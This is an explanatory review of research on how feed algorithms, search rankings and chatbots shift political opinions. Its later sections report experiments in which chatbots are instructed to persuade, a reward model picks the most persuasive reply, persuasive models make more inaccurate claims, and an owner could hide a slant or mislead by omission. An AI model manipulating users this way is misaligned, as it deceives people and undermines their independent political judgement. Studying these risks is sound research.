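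All of these participants began on the algorithm, so the study measured only the effect of switching it off, which had no effect in the X experiment either. Someone who had used Facebook for ten years would still have had the friends, pages and groups they had gathered, many of them perhaps on the algorithm's suggestion. The null result therefore leaves open whether Facebook's algorithm had already influenced its users. Nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for users of Meta's platforms, and Meta's algorithms may have had less political effect than X's.

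Studies in which people leave a platform entirely give this explanation some support, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

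#### Was Meta's algorithm in its usual state?

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the algorithm that the chronological feed was compared with. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

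Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency measures, it would have been only about 22% lower. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items, the algorithmic feed contained about 59, and undoing a 24% reduction gives 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. This assumes that the reduction applied throughout the experiment and that both studies measured the same thing, but the dates only partly overlap and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

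*Science*, which had published the original paper, responded with an editorial warning readers about the emergency measures, but did not correct the paper. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes *Science*'s reasons and Meta's defence that it had been transparent. Guess and colleagues had written that a different ranking system might have given different results. The criticism is strongest against the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It is unknown whether that algorithm would also have changed political attitudes, because the critics had data on what people viewed but not on their opinions.

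The episode also shows that a controller can change what people see in the middle of an election. Outsiders still do not know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics registered their plans before the experiment, while platforms do not register even significant changes to their algorithms. A platform could in principle improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it.

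### Reordering hostile posts

Switching an entire algorithm on or off changes many kinds of content at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They ran their experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, also without the company's help, and published it in *Science* in November 2025.

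The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four. For one group, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. For another, it inserted additional flagged posts from other participants' feeds at random positions. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged. The changes began after three days of baseline measurement and lasted a week.

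Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw less of the hostile content became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the group that saw less), so the true effects could be very small. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. About three quarters of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X.

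Pushing posts down cut exposure to hostile political content by 91%, while inserting posts raised it by only 23%. The effects were still about equal in size, which suggests that a modest increase in such content may have as large an effect as removing nearly all of it, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

This seems to contradict the 2023 X experiment, in which switching the algorithm off had no effect and affective polarisation never changed. The results probably differ because a chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas the browser extension moved such posts down the feed regardless of who wrote them. Feelings towards the other party may also depend more on what someone has read in the past few days. The extension changed participants' anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but the researchers found no such change in the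 survey afterwards.

A platform's owner can apparently make a feed less hostile with little loss of engagement. In the earlier version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published study, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Users did not leave in large numbers in either account, and an owner who wanted a more hostile feed would also have had little reason to fear losing them.

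### Slant as a by-product of engagement

X's algorithm could produce these results even if nobody at X preferred conservative opinions. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people most. In the United States in 2023, that happened to be conservative content. The same method could favour the left in another country or on another platform.

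The platform's history is consistent with this explanation. According to Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, a 2022 study found that Twitter, before Elon Musk bought it, amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. This weakens the case for attributing the slant that Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023 to Musk, but it doesn't rule out later changes. Showing that an owner deliberately tilted a feed would require other evidence.

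Ranking by engagement rewards posts that people react to, including those they dislike. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The users rated the posts in random order. The algorithm's selections were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Yet users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

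In August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of which reactions matter most. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and installed an extension that recorded both feeds. The researchers scored the posts on the same values and compared them with each user's answers, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). The accounts people followed reflected their values fairly well, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

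Replies seem to be the main reason. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from likes. A user who argued with an infuriating post could therefore expect to see more like it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Ziv Epstein, the lead researcher, told 404 Media that this might be because X contains more right-wing content or because Democrats argue more with posts they dislike.

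In the 2023 experiment, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds, a far larger relative increase than Republicans and independents experienced. Yet Republicans and independents, not Democrats, seem to have changed their opinions. Democrats may have seen the additional posts mainly as something to argue with. The 2024 study cannot settle this because it recorded what people saw and did, not whether their opinions changed.

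Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the findings were out of date. In a post on 18 August 2026, which Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces, Bier confirmed that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". The month before, X had multiplied the weight of that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X had not formally responded, and Bier gave no data that outsiders could use to check the claim. If the claim is right, changing a single weight made the feed far less provocative within weeks.

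Bier also wrote that the company had been aware of the problem, which makes the slant harder to call "unintended". An engineer may create a slant by accident, but once the company has discovered it and knows how to reduce it, leaving it in place is also a decision. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that one alternative, a fairly simple redesign, reduced toxic political posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users say they want to see would also reduce hostility, but might show people more of what they already agree with.

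### Turnout messages and search results

Two older sets of experiments tested what a platform could do if it set out to influence an election. On the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook placed a message at the top of the feeds of about 60 million adults. It encouraged them to vote, linked to polling place information, and showed an "I Voted" button with profile pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 randomly chosen users saw the message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message.

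*A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Robert Bond and colleagues, 2012) matched millions of these users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The version without pictures had no measurable effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 additional votes, including votes from friends it influenced indirectly.

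Facebook showed the message to users regardless of party, but a company could show it only to one party's supporters. If 10 million of them saw it, an effect of 0.39 percentage points would bring 39,000 more of them to the polls. In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called this possibility "digital gerrymandering". The company would not have to lie or change anyone's opinion, and nobody could detect the targeting from a single account. Canvassers who visit people at home have had a much larger effect per person, but a platform can reach tens of millions of people in a day at almost no cost.

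The other experiments concerned search engines. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections*, gave undecided voters short descriptions of two candidates and asked which they preferred. The voters then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine. All could reach the same web pages, but the order of the results favoured one candidate, the other or neither. Afterwards they stated their preferences again. Across five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, biased rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more.

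This percentage is easy to misread. Epstein and Robertson measured how much the number of people supporting the favoured candidate grew relative to where it had started:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

In an online experiment with 2,100 Americans, the shift was 37.1%. If 40 people in 100 supported a candidate at first, about 55 would afterwards, a gain of 15 percentage points. That is still much larger than any effect researchers have measured on a social media feed. Most participants did not notice the bias, particularly when the researchers hid it by placing one result for the other candidate near the top.

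Critics object that the setting exaggerated the effect. The American participants were choosing between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010, and most knew almost nothing about either. They had one source of information and no adverts, friends or news reports to contradict it. The researchers asked for their preferences immediately, so they did not measure how long the shift would last or how anyone would vote. In India, where the participants were real voters during the 2014 national election, the effect was much smaller. This agrees with the evidence from television and campaign visits that people are hardest to persuade when they have already heard both sides.

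The experiments also don't show that a real search engine has behaved this way. Google's head of search at the time, Amit Singhal, denied that the company had ever reordered results to manipulate opinion. Gauthier and colleagues note that audits of Google's search engine, including one led by Robertson, found little evidence that it traps people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable information. When Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017, a warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%.

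### From opinions to elections

Almost all of this evidence covers short periods. The browser experiment changed feeds for one week, the X experiment for seven weeks and the Meta experiment for three months. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the change in feelings towards the other party persists. It could fade, as the effect of a canvasser's visit does, or accumulate over years, as the influence of Fox News apparently did. Accumulation would be more likely if users keep adding accounts that the algorithm recommends.

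The participants were also heavier users than most people. About 21% of American adults use X, according to a Pew figure that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites for Science Media Centre Spain. If the algorithm shifted all of their views on the Trump investigations as much as it shifted the participants' views, the change among all adults would be 0.21 × 5.5, or about 1.2 percentage points. The actual change is probably smaller, since occasional users see less of the feed. It could be larger if journalists and politicians repeat what they read on X in newspapers and parliaments, as Laspra suggests they do.

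A result from one platform may not apply to another, or even to the same platform a few years later. In a commentary on Piccardi's study, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that Twitter as it was four years earlier may be a poor guide to X today. Bier's account of the reply weight illustrates how quickly a finding can become outdated.

No study has shown that a feed's ranking changed whom people voted for. The X experiment shifted views on issues that mattered in the 2024 campaign but did not change party identification, and most Americans vote for the party they identify with. Bond and colleagues used voting records, but they tested a message about turnout. The closest evidence on vote choice comes from people who deactivated Facebook in 2020, and it is inconclusive.

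Experiments that compare individuals may also miss effects on society as a whole. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, but are a poor way to study collective outcomes such as a country's polarisation. If politicians write angrier speeches because angry posts do well, people on the chronological feed will hear those speeches too. They would then look similar to people on the algorithmic feed, even though the algorithm had changed politics for both groups.

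## How strongly can a chatbot persuade people when told to?

A chatbot can be told which side to take, and it writes its own arguments and answers each user's objections, whereas a ranking algorithm can only choose among posts people have already written. In experiments since late 2024, researchers have told chatbots to argue for a side and measured how far a single conversation moved people's opinions. Most of the shifts were larger than those from changing a feed. But the participants were paid volunteers, and most answered the final questions within minutes of the conversation.

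### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest of these studies and was published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website, to talk with language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and used 19 models, each instructed to win the person over to a particular position. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

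Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect, which is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation, averaged 9.4 points. These are points on the agreement scale, though Hackenburg and colleagues call them percentage points. A person could move from 30 to 39 and still disagree with the statement.

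Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text by the model GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and talking with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more than that. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made a chatbot more persuasive. Post-training increased the effect by up to 51%, and the best instruction increased it by 27%.

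| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
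| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The first row shows a trend across all the models. Among commercial models alone, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was wider than the 3.19 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's post-training methods are not clear to outsiders, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

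Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the much larger British study.

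### How a reward model chooses a reply

A reward model is a second AI model that scores the output of the first. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how much the participant's opinion had changed. It learned to predict that change from the text of a conversation up to any point. Each time a new participant typed a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

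Suppose a user objects that a new railway would cost too much, and the chatbot drafts three replies. In the first it disputes the cost, in the second it accepts the cost but lists the jobs the railway would create, and in the third it describes a commuter's day. If the reward model predicts that these would shift the user's opinion by 3, 5 and 2 points, the user sees only the second reply and isn't told about the others.

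This method does not change the chatbot, so a company can use it with a model it cannot retrain. It does need many conversations in which someone has measured how much opinions changed. A more common technique, training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, had no clear effect. The reward model helped commercial models less than open ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were more alike, so there was less to choose from.

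The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's cooperation.

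### More claims, more errors

Of the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the most effective was to present facts and evidence. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

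The researchers had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, and professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings to a sample. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, a user would read nine or more inaccurate claims in one conversation instead of about two. The same version was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Adding the reward model to open models reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

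False claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to supply many facts quickly may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

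Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, post-training and personalisation would move people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

A controller could use a chatbot to mislead people without stating falsehoods. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument made only of accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. Checking each claim separately would not detect this.

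### Persuading voters about candidates

People often hold opinions on policy less firmly than opinions on candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could change opinions on candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

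In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opponents of the candidate they argued for by up to 10 points. About one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed their answer when asked how they would vote if the election were that day. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. The smaller American effect fits the evidence from campaign visits, since few American voters in 2024 had anything left to learn about Trump.

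Here too, chatbots were far less persuasive when told not to use facts. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Rand thinks they were probably reproducing a pattern in their training data. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the errors were uneven even though the models were told to stay truthful. An operator that gave every party the same chatbot, told to be truthful, could therefore still treat the parties unequally.

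The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put some of them on guard, but it also means they had agreed to listen. They reported how they intended to vote, and the researchers did not check how they voted.

### Chatbots compared with campaign adverts

Unlike the experiments above, the two in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a campaign advert. They involved 10,417 Americans. In the first, some participants talked with the chatbot Claude about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. Each raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks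 later. It made no difference whether Claude introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

The second experiment used a newer version of Claude, three issues and real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better than the adverts, and on one measure it did slightly worse.

Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven of them on 19,145 people. In August 2025, four chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and an advert by 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers adapted the advert's figure from their earlier study.

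In November 2025 the researchers tested four models, each arguing against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, relative to a group that had no political conversation. The order was the same on both issues, but the estimates are very uncertain, and Claude's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 29%. The researchers recorded only one refusal in the whole experiment, by Claude.

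Better models may not explain all of the improvement since the earlier study. In that study, the researchers told Claude to build rapport and show vulnerability, in the style of deep canvassing, which did poorly in the British experiments. The newer chatbots had different instructions and wrote more, typically 614 words per conversation in August 2025 compared with 281 in the earlier study. The comparison with adverts is also between single contacts of different lengths, since a seven-turn conversation takes more of a person's time than a one-minute advert.

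The newer study also casts doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through facts. Chen, Kalla and Le copied the instruction that had worked best in Britain. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, so a controller can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another. In the transcripts, changes of opinion were strongly correlated with suggestions such as signing a petition, but had no clear correlation with named sources and numbers. The suggestions may not have caused the changes, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the user already seems to agree.

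### The cost of starting a conversation

An advert interrupts people who are doing something else, but a conversation needs their consent. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated what a campaign would have to spend on both exposure and acceptance:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

They tried three ways of getting people to talk with a chatbot: an ordinary advert on Meta's platforms, a similar advert that offered $1 for a conversation, and recruitment through Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

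| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage in the last column depends almost entirely on the assumption that adverts lose far more of their effect outside the experiment than chatbots do. In the experiment, both had the same lasting effect, 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advert would keep only 1% of that, because viewers at home pay less attention, but that a real chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. With the median, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded person. If chatbots also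 kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost between about $340 and $530. Chatbots would probably lose some of their effect, since the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the people on Prolific. These costs are also for persuading someone to support a tuition policy, which is easier than changing their vote.

The figures on scale depend less on these guesses. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than one in 100. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. YouTube could show an advert to 42 million people in a month. An outsider is therefore limited mainly by how many people it can get to talk to the chatbot, however good the chatbot is.

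The owner of a popular chatbot does not have to recruit anyone, because people already use it for their own reasons and some of them ask about elections. Chen and colleagues spent only about $0.05 to run each conversation, and almost all their other spending went on finding people to talk to. An owner already pays the running costs as part of its business.

The owner would still need users to accept these conversations. A chatbot that responded to a question about when the polls close by starting a nine-minute argument about immigration would annoy its users, and if it kept doing so, journalists would soon notice. An owner would more plausibly slant the answers to questions that people ask anyway, which is a different kind of influence from the open advocacy in these experiments.

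### What happens when users suspect bias

People might also discount what a chatbot tells them if they think it favours the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to be persuasive but truthful, and had three rounds of conversation to change their mind.

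Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw no message. The second read that AI systems in general can be biased. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans and Trump for Democrats. The material about Altman was genuine.

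Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. The general message about bias made no measurable difference.

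The people who saw the stronger warning stayed engaged, writing more than the others and arguing more with the chatbot. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which could matter more in the long run than the chatbot being less persuasive in one conversation.

An openly partisan chatbot would apparently keep most of its persuasive power, at least over people who keep talking to it. But whoever controls it could expect it to persuade more if it appeared neutral, which is a reason to hide a slant. The same finding is a problem for honest companies, because a politician who accuses a balanced chatbot of bias may make it less able to correct false beliefs. It is unclear how far the result applies to elections, because DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one model on economic questions, and it always argued for the view that most experts hold.

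### The sceptical case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published in July 2025 before most of the results above, Simon and Altay argue that people have greatly overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections. Forecasters had predicted chaos in the 2024 elections, when about half of the world's population could vote, but it did not happen. Simon and Altay think politicians who were willing to lie did far more damage than AI.

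Simon and Altay mainly argue that voters' attention is limited. AI makes political messages cheap to produce, but messages were never scarce, and voters can read only so many. Voters already get most of their news from a few sources they trust, and they look for material that suits their views. This explains well why floods of AI-generated text and fake videos had so little visible effect. It also fits the trouble Chen and colleagues had recruiting people to talk with a chatbot, which Simon and Altay cite. The argument is much weaker against a company whose chatbot has become one of voters' few trusted sources. In the survey Simon and Altay rely on, 7% of people used generative AI for political news and 27% trusted it for that. Estimates of the share of people using AI for information about the 2026 American midterms ran from 8% to 40%.

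They also doubted that personalised messages would make much difference, and the British experiments support this. They predicted that people would dismiss chatbots they saw as politically biased, much as conspiracy theorists dismiss Wikipedia. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment only partly supports this prediction, since the warnings removed about a quarter of the effect.

Later evidence gives less support to other parts of the essay. Simon and Altay wrote that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Chen, Kalla and Le have since found that newer models are more persuasive than campaign adverts. Simon and Altay also suggested that chatbots might be most persuasive when the evidence supports their case, because they seemed to persuade by supplying facts. They left this question open, and the later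 evidence is mixed. In Britain, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, but the most persuasive chatbots were also among the least accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2026 study by Thomas Costello and others in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories.

Their hardest point to answer is that voters rarely change sides, even under sustained pressure. *Don't Panic (Yet)* describes a campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. A chatbot that moves one American in 25 during a single conversation looks powerful by comparison, but two thirds of the shift in attitudes had disappeared within a month, and those voters would have heard from the other side before election day. Regular use might have a more lasting effect. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots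 to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached to them, but none of the experiments here, including theirs, followed anyone through months of conversations with the same chatbot.

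## Can a chatbot sway people without trying to persuade them?

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually want information or help with a task, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. Its answers can still be slanted, because an answer of a few hundred words leaves out most of what is relevant. In experiments, people have adopted an assistant's slant while working on tasks such as planning a budget or writing a short essay. Researchers who tested ordinary products before the 2026 midterm elections also found slants, which ranged from barely detectable to extreme depending on how the researchers phrased their questions.

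### How slant enters an ordinary answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot how two Senate candidates differ. The chatbot turns the question into search terms, reads some of the results, and chooses which facts to include and in what order. Each step can slant the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, which candidate the comparison favours may depend on whether it covers abortion and healthcare or crime and taxes.

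A chatbot's omissions may depend on what information it can find. NPR describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions but wrote that her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had less detailed material publicly available. A chatbot can thus give less space to a candidate who has published little, without anyone intending it.

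A chatbot's choice of sources can also sway people. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that address this problem, so it has a financial interest in finding it.

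A chatbot can also frame the same facts in different ways. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defence. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots that gave the same accurate budget information. One framed it in favour of cuts, for example by stressing what the money could do for schools and healthcare, another framed it in favour of an increase, and the third was neutral. People who talked with either of the first two moved in the direction of its frame, compared with those who had the neutral chatbot.

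Some people moved the other way. A third of the conservatives who talked with the chatbot favouring cuts hardened their original position, and so did more than half of the liberals who talked with the one favouring an increase. The study was exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not complete it, so those who remained may have been unusual.

### Policy opinions and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans two tasks and a chatbot to help with them. Hidden text in front of each message made the chatbot lean liberal or conservative, or left it neutral. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but not that it might be biased.

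In the first task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act, a 1900 conservation law. They used the chatbot much like a search engine, and about 81% of their opening questions asked what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support among members of both parties. The odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot.

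The liberal chatbot did not increase support for those topics more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one already moved both parties in the liberal direction. Yet the neutral chatbot had refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. A chatbot can therefore change its users' opinions even if it usually declines to state any.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final version. The table shows how far people moved, in percentage points of the budget, when the chatbot leaned against their party.

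| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only the last of these changes could plausibly be due to chance. These changes are also harder to explain by ignorance than those in the first task, since most people already have views on police and schools. But nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion of their budget, so they were open to advice. That may be one reason they resisted less than the people in Wise's experiment.

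Fisher and colleagues also found no clear difference between the slanted chatbots and the neutral one in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition. The chatbots differed in emphasis, with the conservative one writing more about safety and security and the liberal one more about fairness.

Only 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't notice. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected on a few measures, but this evidence is weak because the researchers could not assign that knowledge at random. The study tested one old model, GPT-3.5, with strong instructions, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. An owner who wanted to avoid attention would presumably choose a milder slant, which might also have less effect.

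### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant has even less room to argue than a chatbot, since it only proposes the next few words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to favour one side. This assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

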